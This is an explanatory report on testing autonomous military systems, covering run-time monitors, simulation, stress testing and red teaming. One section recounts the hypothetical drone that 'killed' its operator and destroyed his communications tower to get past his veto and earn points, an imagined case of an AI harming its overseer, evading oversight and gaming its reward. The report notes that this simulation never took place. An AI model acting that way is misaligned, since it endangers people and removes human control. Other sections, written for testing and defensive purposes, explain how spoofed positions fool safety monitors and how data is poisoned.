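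Engineers can try to prove a substitute claim, such as that a network will still give a photograph the label "civilian", as people did, after small changes to the image. They can also replace the camera with a second network that generates images. One problem in the 2026 competition does this for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The problem's designers describe the scene with four numbers, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for changes in the surroundings, and a network turns these into an image. A tool can then check all the images that those four numbers can produce, but the check doesn't cover a puddle or an enemy's painted line that the generator never draws.

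### A monitor that takes over

Run-time assurance is most useful where the limit is easy to state and the controller is too complex to prove. In the standard design that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the system repeats the following steps many times a second:

1. The complex controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where that command would take the vehicle, and whether a simple fallback manoeuvre could still keep it within the limit from there.
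3. If it could, the switching rule passes the command on. Otherwise it activates the fallback.
4. The fallback stays in control until the vehicle is safe again or, in some designs, until a person resets the system.

The monitor has to act before the vehicle reaches the limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit the wall yet, but nothing can prevent the crash.

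A drone flying straight at a boundary at speed v, with braking at a rate a, needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 50 m/s, with braking of 5 m/s², that is 2,500/10, or 250 metres. If half a second passes before the brakes take effect, the drone covers another 25 metres, so the monitor must act at least 275 metres before the boundary. A fixed-wing drone that cannot stop has to turn instead. With the same acceleration sideways, its turning circle has a radius of v²/a, or 500 metres, so with the same delay the monitor must act at least 525 metres before the boundary.

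The guarantee does not depend on the complex controller, which may be badly trained or full of bugs. The drone will still stop in time if the monitor, the switch and the brakes work. Engineers can also retrain the controller without repeating the safety proof, whereas they would have to start a statistical test again. Collins Aerospace's slides *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) combine the two methods by placing a learned component inside such an arrangement and, ideally, proving the arrangement correct with formal methods. The learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but this should not affect safety.

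The guarantee depends on how accurately the model describes the vehicle. If ice or a heavy load reduces the drone's braking to 4 m/s², it will cross the boundary at about 22 m/s and stop about 60 metres outside. Engineers can allow for this by assuming the worst braking and the strongest tailwind they expect, but the monitor will then intervene earlier and more often. They also have to decide how bad the worst case can be, which in war depends partly on the enemy.

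### A false position

False satellite signals can mislead the monitor just as they can mislead a simple cut-off. Suppose an enemy uses them to make the drone appear 300 metres further inside the boundary than it is. When the reported distance falls to 275 metres, the monitor acts, but the drone is already 25 metres outside and stops 300 metres outside. Every component has worked correctly and the proof contains no mistake, but the proof assumes that the reported position is true, and here it is false.

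Hobbs and colleagues recommend additional monitors that look for failed or outdated sensors and for readings outside a reasonable range. These monitors would probably catch a position that jumps 300 metres in an instant, but might miss one that drifts by a metre a second for five minutes. A second source of position, such as inertial sensors that track the drone's own movements, makes the deception harder, provided the enemy cannot mislead both sources.

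An enemy who can imitate the signal can also use it to stop a drone remotely. If the false signal makes a drone in the middle of its area appear to be at the edge, the monitor will halt it.

### The ground-collision system on the F-16

The best-known run-time safeguard in military service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, fitted to US Air Force F-16s since 2014. The pilot takes the place of the complex controller. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery immediately, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain plus a safety margin. When the path touches the margin, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

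In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page by the F-16's manufacturer, lists 12 saves and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated, so one count may be newer. A conscious pilot might have pulled up without the system, but there is much less doubt when the pilot has blacked out, as in the Arizona case. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science of two more pilots who blacked out over Nevada and regained consciousness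 during the automatic pull-up.

Its designers ranked three requirements in order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because pilots would switch off a system that interrupted them needlessly. To find out when an intervention would be unwelcome, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground and recover when they felt they had to. The designers decided from the results that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before recovery became impossible. It also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, when a sudden climb could cause an accident.

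The laboratory says that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. That is an excellent record for a backup to a trained pilot, but a poor one for a sole defence, since it misses one crash in 50. If an autonomous controller heads for a forbidden area on one mission in 100, and a monitor misses one in 50 of those cases, the drone will enter the area about once in 5,000 missions. This estimate assumes that the controller and monitor fail independently, which they won't if both rely on the same incorrect position data.

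Conditions also favour the F-16, because the ground doesn't move, the Air Force can map it in advance, and climbing away from it is nearly always safe. The safeguard does not activate if a subsystem it needs has failed, which is sensible when a pilot can take over. On a drone with no pilot, an enemy who caused such a failure would remove the protection altogether.

### Official studies and guidance

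The US Air Force was starting to make far greater use of autonomous systems when it commissioned *Understanding and Avoiding Unintended Behaviors in Autonomous Systems* (2020) from its Scientific Advisory Board. The Institute for Defense Analyses contributed Wojton and Porter's *Briefing to the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board*, on how testing could help avoid such behaviours.

The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook recommends run-time assurance mainly as a way to test more boldly. It describes a deterministic "wrapper" around the software under test that can steer the vehicle into a safe condition. Testers can then let an immature controller try difficult manoeuvres without losing the aircraft. The guidebook says the wrapper adds complexity, uses computing power and must itself be verified. It also describes defining a safety boundary with many dimensions and checking it in real time as "a significant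 challenge".

It also suggests that monitors might use machine learning to detect anomalies. That would lose much of the benefit of having a monitor, because engineers can trust one only if it is simple enough to prove correct. A learned detector may be useful for raising an alarm, but if it decides when the fallback takes over, testers must again rely on sample tests instead of proof. The same difficulty rules out a monitor that reliably blocks attacks on civilians, since it would have to recognise civilians better than the weapon does. Run-time assurance can confine a weapon to an area and a period, but unproved software still chooses the targets within those limits.

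### When stopping is dangerous

On a test range, a vehicle that stops or flies home is usually safe. In combat, a drone that hovers at a boundary is an easy target, and one that returns to its launch point may lead the enemy to its crew. A robotic truck that halts whenever something blocks its path can trap a convoy in an ambush. An enemy who has seen the truck do this can stop it by pushing a cart into the road.

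Designers can provide several fallbacks, but these may conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft about to hit the ground and cross a boundary at the same time. One design handles the most urgent danger first, so the aircraft climbs and may cross the boundary. Another design, which costs more and takes longer to develop, plans a single manoeuvre that avoids both. Every fallback also complicates the switching rule, which engineers need to keep simple enough to verify.

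Controlling the weapon separately from the vehicle answers part of the objection. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish fallbacks that make one emergency manoeuvre from those that finish the task with a simpler, verified controller. A drone with the second kind of fallback could lock its weapon when the monitor intervenes and continue along a route that engineers have checked. For a weapon sent to attack, locking it usually means missing a target that commanders can try to hit again. A ship's defences have no equally safe fallback, because the crew may die if the system holds fire, and it may shoot down an airliner if it fires. The designers must decide in advance which error the system should risk, and a proof can show only that the system follows their decision.

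## Modelling and simulation

Most of the evidence about what a drone's software will attack has to come from simulation, because proofs and run-time monitors cannot settle the question and live trials are too slow and expensive to cover many conditions. The value of that evidence depends on how closely the simulation resembles the conditions in which troops will use the weapon.

### Live, virtual and constructive

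The US armed forces classify simulations by whether the people and equipment in them are real. In a live simulation, both are real. In a virtual simulation, real people operate simulated equipment. In a constructive simulation, both are simulated.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, has used constructive, virtual and live testing to develop software that flies fighter aircraft. In a constructive simulation in 2020, AI agents, programs that choose their own manoeuvres, fought one another in simulated F-16s. The winning agent then fought an F-16 pilot in a virtual-reality simulator. In a live test in 2023, agents flew a real, modified F-16 against an F-16 with a human pilot.

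Testers can also combine live, virtual and constructive simulation. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that in December 2022, AI agents flew a real, modified F-16 against simulated adversaries and with simulated weapons. The Department of Defense recommends starting with mostly constructive tests and adding virtual and live parts as a system matures. A simulated opponent makes a flight safer, but it can only do what its programmers have allowed for.

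### One campaign, step by step

Suppose an armed force is developing a drone that searches a valley for mobile radar trucks and attacks them. The testers start with a question that a simulation can answer, such as how often the drone attacks other vehicles, and agree on how to count the errors. In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends using a government-owned simulator, because a developer who builds both the weapon and the simulator used to test it has an interest in the result.

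The testers first build the valley, with its terrain, roads, weather and farm trucks. They then model what the drone's camera would record, including blur and noise, and decide how the enemy behaves. The radar trucks might move every hour, hide under netting or park beside decoys. If possible, the testers run the drone's actual software in this world, since a simplified copy may not have the same faults. Two popular simulation engines, Unity and Unreal, handle rotations differently, so a team that combines models from both has to convert the rotations, and a mistake could point the simulated camera the wrong way.

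Simulating a half-hour mission 10,000 times at normal speed would take one computer about 208 days. At 100 times normal speed, it would take about two days. But some decision software is built to run only in real time, and speeding it up can make its behaviour unrealistic. Testers then need to use many computers at once. They also run the software on the type of processor the drone uses to check that it decides quickly enough.

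For the large batches, testers can use automatic domain randomisation, which developers also use to train software. For each run, the computer picks new settings for the surroundings, such as light, weather and terrain, and for the drone, such as sensor noise or a weak actuator. A person still has to choose the range for each setting. If visibility in the simulated valley never falls below a kilometre, testers will learn nothing from 10,000 runs about fog that limits the camera to 300 metres. Because the computer picks settings for variety, the share of runs that fail is not the failure rate that troops should expect.

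The next step is boundary testing, in which testers look for the conditions where the drone's behaviour changes. Suppose the drone always recognises a truck at 2,000 metres and never does at 5,000. Testing every three metres between those distances would take 1,000 runs. If testers instead start at the midpoint and keep halving the interval that contains the change, ten runs will locate the boundary to within about three metres. With many factors and less regular results, they need statistical tools to search for places where the output changes fastest. These searches can still miss an isolated fault. If the drone fails at 2,300 metres only when the sun is directly behind the truck, successful runs at 2,200 and 2,400 metres would not reveal it.

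Live flights are also most useful at this boundary, because another success in easy conditions or another failure in hopeless ones teaches the testers little. If live flights disagree with the simulation, the department says, the cause is usually a flaw in the simulator's models or assumptions. For example, the simulator might omit engine vibration that blurs the real camera's pictures at full throttle. The testers would then add the vibration, check it against more flights and repeat the simulated runs that had left it out. If live and simulated results agree, the testers widen the test from the camera and its recognition software to everything the drone uses to perceive its surroundings, then to the whole drone and to groups of drones.

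The department's Joint Digital Autonomy Range process organises this cycle so that programmes can share it. Testers alternate between many approximate tests and a few accurate ones, and programmes that use the same software framework can reuse each other's models. Testers need both kinds of test because they can cover huge numbers of cases only by simplifying them, while the most accurate tests, such as operational trials, cost too much to cover more than a few cases.

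### Making a rare failure common

In a mature system, the failures that matter may be so rare that even a fast simulator hardly ever produces one. Suppose a drone attacks a farm truck only when its rangefinder cuts out while glare hides the truck's cab. If each happens independently in one mission in 1,000, they coincide in one mission in a million. To estimate that rate to within about 10%, testers need to see about 100 failures, because the random variation in such a count is roughly its square root, here 10. With plain sampling, they would need 100 million runs, which would take more than three years at one run a second.

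Importance sampling gets the same precision from far fewer runs. The testers make each fault occur in one run in ten, so the two coincide in one run in 100, and 10,000 runs produce about 100 failures. Each fault is now 100 times too common, so the testers count each failure as only 1/100 × 1/100, or 1/10,000, of a failure:

estimated rate = (100 × 1/10,000) / 10,000 = 1 in 1,000,000

The margin of error is still about 10%, but the runs take less than three hours.

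The testers have to know which faults to make more common. Suppose an unrelated flaw also makes the drone attack a farm truck once in 100,000 missions. The testers have about a 90% chance of missing this flaw in their 10,000 runs. If they miss it, they will report a failure rate that is one-eleventh of the true rate.

The weight of 1/10,000 is also right only if each fault occurs once in 1,000 missions. If an enemy dazzles the rangefinder with a laser on every mission, the drone will fail whenever there is glare, which is once in 1,000 missions, or 1,000 times the estimated rate. The testers could not detect this error from the simulated results, because they would still see 100 failures and a 10% margin of error.

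### Searching for the likeliest failure

Testers who do not know which faults to make more common can have a computer look for them. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) searched for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. They tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns airline pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb, descend or hold their course. It was due to replace an older system, TCAS. They counted a failure whenever two aircraft came within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

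A simulated encounter proceeds in steps of one second, and at each step the pilots may turn, climb or change speed. Some of these actions are more likely than others. The search scores each complete encounter roughly as follows:

score = ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ − penalty

Here p₁ is the probability of what the pilots do in the first step, and so on. The penalty is zero if the aircraft nearly collide, and otherwise grows with the distance by which they miss. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so among encounters that end in a near collision, the most likely one scores highest. Three actions with a probability of 1/10 each have a combined chance of one in 1,000 and score −6.9. Two actions with a probability of 1/2 each, followed by one of 1/100, have a combined chance of one in 400 and score −6.0, so they rank higher in the search.

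The computer starts by trying actions largely at random. It then returns more often to opening sequences of actions that have led to high scores, while still trying some new ones. It controls only the seeds, the starting numbers from which the simulator generates its random events, and does not need access to the collision-avoidance software's internal workings. It can recreate any encounter exactly by reusing the same seeds.

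Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 iterations for each, and found near collisions in 18. In a comparison that gave both methods the same computing time on a laptop, plain random sampling found none. In one failure, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a simulated pilot took to react to an instruction to climb. By the time he began to climb, he was below the other aircraft and climbed towards it.

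The team also found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. In some of these, the aircraft exchanged conflicting messages about which should climb, and all three received the same instruction. The ACAS X developers already knew of this rare problem and were working on it. The search results became part of the evidence for certifying the system. RTCA, a US body that writes aviation standards, accepted the system in September 2018.

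A search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists. In the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed it. The failures the search did find depend on the model of how pilots fly. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) makes this dependence explicit for ACAS X, because the search scores each step by the logarithm of a known probability. For two-aircraft encounters, Lee's team took these probabilities from a statistical model based on radar records from across US airspace.

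Even in civil aviation, the choice of encounters makes a great difference. Lee and colleagues reproduce results from studies at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which ran both systems on several sets of simulated encounters:

| Set of encounters | Number | Near collisions with TCAS | Near collisions with ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM, based on US radar records | 6 million | 2.2 in 10,000 | 1.7 in 10,000 | 20% |
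| SAVAL | 75 million | 4.4 in 10,000 | 3.6 in 10,000 | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 410 in 10,000 | 187 in 10,000 | 54% |

ACAS X did better than TCAS on all three sets, so choosing between them was fairly easy. But ACAS X's rate of near collisions was over 100 times higher on the last set than on the first. To judge how safe ACAS X is, and not just whether it is safer than TCAS, an official has to know which set most resembles real air traffic.

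In war, a search guided by these probabilities can miss the most important cases. Some of the near collisions occurred because a pilot in level flight suddenly climbed or dived towards an aircraft he was about to pass. Lee and colleagues reasonably treated such moves as extremely unlikely, since airline pilots don't normally fly like that, and noted that making ACAS X guard against them would cause more unnecessary alerts. An enemy pilot may make them on purpose. If testers score his moves by how often ordinary pilots make them, the search will rank his best attack near the bottom of the list. Testers can instead stop penalising unlikely moves and search for any that defeat the weapon. This shows which attacks are possible but not how likely they are, and the search can still use only moves that somebody has put into the simulator.

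### Validating a model for a stated use

Testers validate a model for a particular use, because a model accurate enough for one purpose may be misleading for another. If simulated and real drones turn and brake alike in winds of up to 15 metres a second, testers can use the simulator to check whether the drone stays within a boundary in those winds. The comparison does not validate the simulator for stronger winds or for showing how a truck looks through an infrared camera.

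A simulation can match the average result of live tests and still understate the risk of failure, so the Department of Defense tells testers to compare the spread of results as well. Suppose a drone must stop within 270 metres, and its average stopping distance is 250 metres both in simulation and in live flights. The standard deviation is four metres in simulation and ten in live flights. If the distances follow a normal distribution, the drone overshoots less than once in a million simulated stops but about once in 44 live ones. Thirty live stops would probably reveal the difference in spread, but they could not confirm a failure rate of one in a million. Even with a corrected model, testers would have to extrapolate far beyond their measurements to estimate a rate that low.

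The ACAS X developers used flight tests mainly to find such errors. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes two major developmental flight tests, in which crews flew scripted encounters in controlled airspace, and a nine-month operational evaluation across the United States. The developmental flights produced data for improving the system and its test methods, but the developers did not expect them to show that it met its safety requirements. The system had fewer than two near collisions per 10,000 encounters on the radar-based set, so the developers could never have flown enough encounters to measure the rate.

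Developers can check most parts of such a model against records. In the simulator that Lee and colleagues used, every pilot obeyed instructions perfectly after a delay of three or five seconds. Airlines and regulators can measure how long real pilots take to respond and how often they disobey. The radar records behind the encounter model come from aircraft whose pilots had no reason to hide how they normally fly.

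Enemy equipment is hard to model, although analysts can sometimes measure a captured jammer or record the signals of one in use. How an enemy will use that equipment against a weapon they have not yet met is harder still to model. They may turn the jammer on only in the last ten seconds of an attack, or leave it running beside a hospital. Past wars provide some records, but the enemy fought them against other weapons and will probably change their methods once the new one appears.

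A learning program can play the enemy and try thousands of tactics. In the simulated valley, it might discover that radar trucks survive longer if they park among farm trucks. It will not discover that a wet tarpaulin changes a truck's infrared image unless the simulator includes tarpaulins, water and their effect on heat. A human red team can suggest the tarpaulin, and engineers can then measure its effect and add it to the model. But nobody can check in advance whether the full list of tactics matches what the enemy will do. According to the Department of Defense, one limitation of adversarial testing is that its assumptions about adversaries may not match real threats. This understates the problem for a weapon, whose safety may depend on those assumptions more than on anything else in the model.

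### From simulated dogfights to real ones

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme provides one of the best public comparisons of simulated and real performance in a military system. It began in 2019 and focused on dogfights, in which two aircraft manoeuvre within sight of each other. Each agent learned by practising in simulation.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), by one of the competing teams, describes the simulated contest. The simulator used a detailed model of how an F-16 flies, and the agents fought opponents including simple programs written for DARPA, other teams' agents and expert human pilots. The team's agent came second in the final tournament and had beaten a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course in all five fights. The winning agent, from the company Heron Systems, beat an F-16 pilot with the call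 sign "Banger" in five straight dogfights in August 2020, according to DARPA (2020).

The agent had far more information than a pilot could have in combat. An Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the event called its aiming "superhuman", but Aviation Today (2020) reported that it had perfect information about the state of both aircraft. It did not have to find its opponent with radar or guess the opponent's speed. The Next Web (2020) quoted the programme's manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, as saying that "modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed", and reported a worry that the AI might have been exploiting some quirk of the simulation.

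The agents first flew a real aircraft, the X-62A, in December 2022. The X-62A is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft, and it carried a safety pilot who could take over. In DARPA's report on these flights, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, by then the programme's manager, said that there had been no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". He did not specify them. DARPA had originally planned to fly the agents in smaller aircraft first, but it skipped that stage and estimated that this saved a year or more.

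The team flew 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. This figure can't be used to measure how far the simulator differed from reality, because the public accounts don't separate corrections of simulator errors from new features and ordinary repairs. Because the software changed over the course of the programme, the 21 flights cannot count as 21 trials of a single system.

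In September 2023 the AI-controlled X-62A flew against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team started with defensive manoeuvres and then moved on to nose-to-nose engagements. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, a speed that covers that distance in little more than a second. The safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during these dogfights.

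That is good evidence that the agents could fly close to another aircraft without endangering it, at least within the limits the team set, but much weaker evidence about who would win. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reported that the Pentagon had not disclosed whether the agents beat the human pilot. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, had said in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely" in DARPA's work on crewed and uncrewed combat, but added that this was true of the way DARPA had structured the test.

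The live dogfights also left out much of what makes combat difficult. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by an experimental test pilot of remotely piloted aircraft, notes that the X-62A had not yet used real-world sensors, flown in contested environments or faced uncooperative opponents. The live flights resembled the simulations in these respects, so a close match between them would not show that either was realistic about combat.

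The Air Force has since added a real sensor. *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the X-62A made 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a crewed T-38 jet over eight flights, in tests that ended in April 2026. The agent used live data from an infrared sensor and locked on to the target itself, which people had done in the earlier tests. Lockheed Martin, which supplied the agent and the sensor, says its AI can do this "reliably". Even if every attempt succeeded, 27 successes support only the claim that the failure rate is below about one in ten. The article mentions no attempt by the T-38's crew to jam or deceive the sensor.

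The Air Force Research Laboratory treats X-62A flights as a necessary stage after training in simulation, and one official involved said they were critical for checking how live flights differ from the simulator. The flights can test the simulator's aerodynamics, timing and, more recently, infrared sensing, but they can test its model of the enemy only if the pilot of the other aircraft is free to act as an enemy would.

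### The drone that "killed" its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a drone simulation. The story was widely reported, but the simulation never took place. In Hamilton's account, the drone earned points for destroying missile sites but needed a human operator's approval for each attack. When the operator refused, the drone killed him because he was preventing it from earning points. After its trainers penalised it for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower he used to send his refusals.

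The story spread worldwide within days. The Air Force denied that it had run any such simulation. Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment, though he still considered the outcome plausible.

Commentators disagreed about whether the correction mattered. Some thought the story illustrated a real problem, because researchers had often seen software in simulated games score points in ways its designers had not intended. Others replied that the story assumed an improbably careless design and that a made-up result was not evidence about any real drone.

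Simple scoring rules can produce the behaviour Hamilton described. Suppose the drone earns ten points for each of ten missile sites, and the operator approves six attacks. If it obeys him, it earns 60 points. If it can kill him without penalty and then attack all ten sites, it earns 100, and training will favour that. With a penalty of 50 points for killing him, the drone would earn only 50, so obedience scores higher. But if destroying the tower carries no penalty and lets it attack all ten sites, it can still earn 100.

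Killing the operator raises the drone's score only if the simulator allows the drone to attack him and the drone can fire without his approval. If its weapon stays locked until he approves each attack, killing him prevents it from attacking any more sites, so it scores less. A real simulation would have shown what happened under one set of rules chosen by its builders. The thought experiment still gives designers a reason to check what a weapon gains when it loses contact with its operator, but it provides no estimate of how often any weapon would behave this way.

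### Shared tools and physical test ranges

Weapons programmes often build their own simulators, which wastes money and makes their results hard to compare. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from Scharre's think tank, CNAS, recommends that the Department of Defense give testers and contractors common, validated modelling and simulation tools. These might include models of the environment, friendly forces and enemy threats.

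The case for sharing models is strongest for terrain, weather and sensors. If ten programmes use the same model of desert dust, each live test can improve it for all of them, and a small programme gets a better model than it could afford alone. Sharing the enemy model is riskier. If it omits a tactic, all ten weapons may pass their tests and still be vulnerable to it. The department could reduce this risk by having separate teams build at least two enemy models, though this would give up some of the savings CNAS has in mind.

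Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who is now a professor at George Mason University, is more worried about relying on simulation at all. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, divides crashes of self-driving cars in California in 2023 into four groups:

| Type of crash | Share | Did designers anticipate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection: the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, and another car hits it from behind | 50% | No |
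| Unexpected action by somebody else | 33% | No |
| Missed detection, for example of a pole or a gate | 10% | Yes |
| Planning mistake, such as a poor path around a cyclist | 7% | Yes |

By Cummings's count, designers had anticipated the types of failure behind only 17% of the crashes. The other types became apparent once the cars were on real roads. She concludes that developers who test weapons AI only in simulation may never discover some of its faults.

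Her main example is a crash in San Francisco in late 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian at night and knocked her into the path of a self-driving car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and she fell underneath it. It had no sensors there and did not detect her, so it pulled over to the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet. Engineers could easily simulate that accident today, but before it happened, somebody would have had to think of simulating a person under the car.

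The percentages are weaker evidence than the example. Cummings calls the false detections "possible", and cars driven by people are also hit from behind in about 30% of crashes, so some of the 50% may be ordinary collisions. Designers also try to remove the faults they anticipate, and if they did this well in simulation, most of the remaining crashes would come from faults they had not anticipated. The figures therefore can't show what proportion of all faults simulation missed.

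Cummings's conclusion doesn't depend on the exact shares, because no simulation can reveal the effect of something its builders left out. CNAS does not propose replacing live tests with simulation, and the Department of Defense describes simulation as a complement to them. In practice, Cummings and CNAS disagree about where to spend additional money. For a weapon with a well-tested simulator and few live trials, Cummings has the better case, but shared tools would do more for a programme that is still building its own model of rain.

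Cummings wants governments to pay for physical test ranges for AI and to share them with companies and allies. Carmakers could find unexpected faults more cheaply by testing their cars on public roads, where people were not trying to defeat them. A test range exposes a weapon to real dust, glare and vibration, but friendly troops still have to play the enemy.

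## Red teaming from the design stage on

A red team plays the enemy on a test range and works out the enemy's tactics so that programmers can put them into a simulator. Its members start with what an enemy wants, such as getting a boat full of explosives past a guard, and what he probably has, such as a jammer, a few fishing boats and a month to watch. They look for a way to achieve that goal with those means, try it on the weapon or a model of it, and record each step so that engineers can repeat the attack after a repair.

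Good engineers try to make their own weapon fail. But they know how they want it to work, and after several years they may no longer notice their assumptions. A newcomer may try something they would have thought too silly to test.

### One patrol boat at four stages

Suppose a navy wants an armed, uncrewed boat to guard its warships in harbour. In the first outline, the boat warns any vessel that comes within 500 metres of a warship and opens fire if the vessel keeps coming at more than 20 knots.

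At this concept stage the red team has only those four pages to attack, but it can already exploit the rule for opening fire. An enemy could approach at 19 knots, or arrange for a speedboat race to pass close to the warship and wait for the patrol boat to fire on it. The second attack is worse, because the boat would be working exactly as its designers intended. The navy can still change anything. It can require an operator to approve each shot, or take the gun off and keep the boat as a lookout, and either change takes a few days of rewriting.

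Suppose a navy decides that a warship's uncrewed boat may fire its gun only with an operator's approval. Officials then draft the requirements for the manufacturer. Approval depends on a radio link, so the red team asks what the boat will do when an enemy jams the link. The draft requires the boat to complete its mission even without a link, which would let an enemy remove the operator's control by switching on a jammer. The officials change the requirement so that the gun locks when the link fails. The red team points out that a jammer will now disarm the boat, so the officials add a second link of a different kind and warn the warship's captain not to rely on the boat alone.

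The team also asks where the manufacturer will get the pictures that train the boat's recognition software. If it buys them from several suppliers, an enemy might slip in some with false labels, so that the software learns to treat vessels with a certain marking as harmless (data poisoning). The manufacturer can easily record the origin of every picture if the navy asks for this before training begins, but it may be impossible to trace the pictures three years later.

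Once a prototype exists, the team can attack real sensors on the water. The team finds that the camera loses small craft against a low sun, and that the boat then relies on its radar, which the team has already learned to deceive. The engineers retrain the software and change how it weighs the two sensors. A third sensor would be a better fix, but the mast has no room for one and the manufacturer has already ordered parts for 40 boats.

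After the navy has fielded the boats, the red team can also study the crews who supervise them. It may notice that, towards the end of a night watch, operators approve almost every shot the boat requests. The navy can shorten the watches, update the software or keep the boats out of crowded water, but it can no longer easily reconsider whether the boat should have a gun. It also has less time to fix any software flaw, because all 40 boats share it and an enemy may already have found it.

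Early findings cost less to act on, but they are also less certain. A team with four pages can show that an attack is conceivable, but not that it works, and a navy cannot change its design for every conceivable attack. The speedboat race needed no further proof because it followed from the rule itself. The camera's trouble with the sun depended on a particular lens, so the team could hardly have found it on paper. A navy that can afford only one round of red teaming therefore has to choose which kind of flaw to risk missing. For a weapon that fires by rule, the early round is probably the better choice, since a mistake in the rule will affect every boat on every patrol.

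### Other methods that look similar

In penetration testing, specialists try to break into a computer system within limits its owner has agreed to. On the patrol boat, they might try to reach the control software through the radio link or a maintenance laptop. A red team may include such specialists, but it also looks for ways to defeat the boat without touching its software, such as the speedboat race.

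Engineers start a hazard analysis with a harmful event, such as an autonomous boat firing on a ferry, and work backwards to the combinations of faults, commands and conditions that could cause it. They might list "wrong position" as a cause and estimate how often the receiver breaks down, but that estimate doesn't cover an enemy who supplies a wrong position when he chooses. A red team can use the engineers' list of causes as a set of targets.

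In failure path testing, testers give software invalid inputs, cut its network connection or fill its memory, and check that it fails in a controlled way. The Department of Defense recommends this in its 2025 guidebook for autonomous systems, and advises programmes to automate the tests and repeat them after each code change. It also warns that mapping every failure path in a complex system is difficult. Failure path testing might reveal that the boat's software restarts when too many messages arrive at once. A red team would then ask who could send those messages, and what the sender could do to the warship during the restart.

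Companies that make chatbots now also use the term "red teaming" for typing prompts to see whether a chatbot will give a harmful answer. Their testers can try thousands of prompts in a day, and a failure is usually text that somebody can read and judge. A harbour trial needs boats, crews and decent weather, and may allow three attempts in a day. An official who hears that a company has red-teamed a weapon's software should ask whether it typed prompts or ran physical trials.

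### What the Pentagon requires and what it is still building

For developmental tests, the guidebook recommends "adversarial testing", in which simulated enemy forces and hostile AI probe the system for weaknesses. It says testers should work out how each weakness would affect the mission, vary their attacks as they learn more and check each layer of the system's defences. The department warns that repeated attacks wear out equipment, so a programme may need extra vehicles. The department also recommends sending dedicated red teams against autonomous systems after they are fielded.

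The guidebook is advisory, but *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) has been binding on operational tests and live fire tests since December 2024. Live fire tests examine whether a system can survive attack and destroy its targets. For systems that use AI, they must now include poisoned data, attempts to deceive the system in use and attempts to extract information from it. Testers must also keep a set of test data that the developer never sees, so that the developer can't tune the software to pass.

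The manual does not mention red teams. Testing against known attacks is useful, but a programme could arguably comply by doing only that, without searching for new ones. The manual also excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, until test methods for it mature. At least some of the AI pilots in DARPA's simulated dogfights learned this way. A weapon built on such a pilot would still have to meet Directive 3000.09, but not the manual's more specific rules on attacks.

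DARPA is trying to create a team that could do this work through a programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, or SABER. Researchers have known since at least 2014 that they can manipulate AI by controlling its inputs, but DARPA's *SABER* explains that they have mostly tried such attacks in conditions far more controlled than a battlefield. The agency therefore considers the security risks of military AI in the field "largely unknown". The programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, said that nobody had fully explored how an enemy might combine different attacks to cause real harm.

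The agency told prospective bidders in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that it would combine several contractors into one red team, so a company that knew only cyber-attacks could bid without experts in physical deception. The test systems include a ground vehicle with colour cameras and a laser scanner, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The team must consider effects on several sensors, since a trick that fools a camera may not affect a laser scanner.

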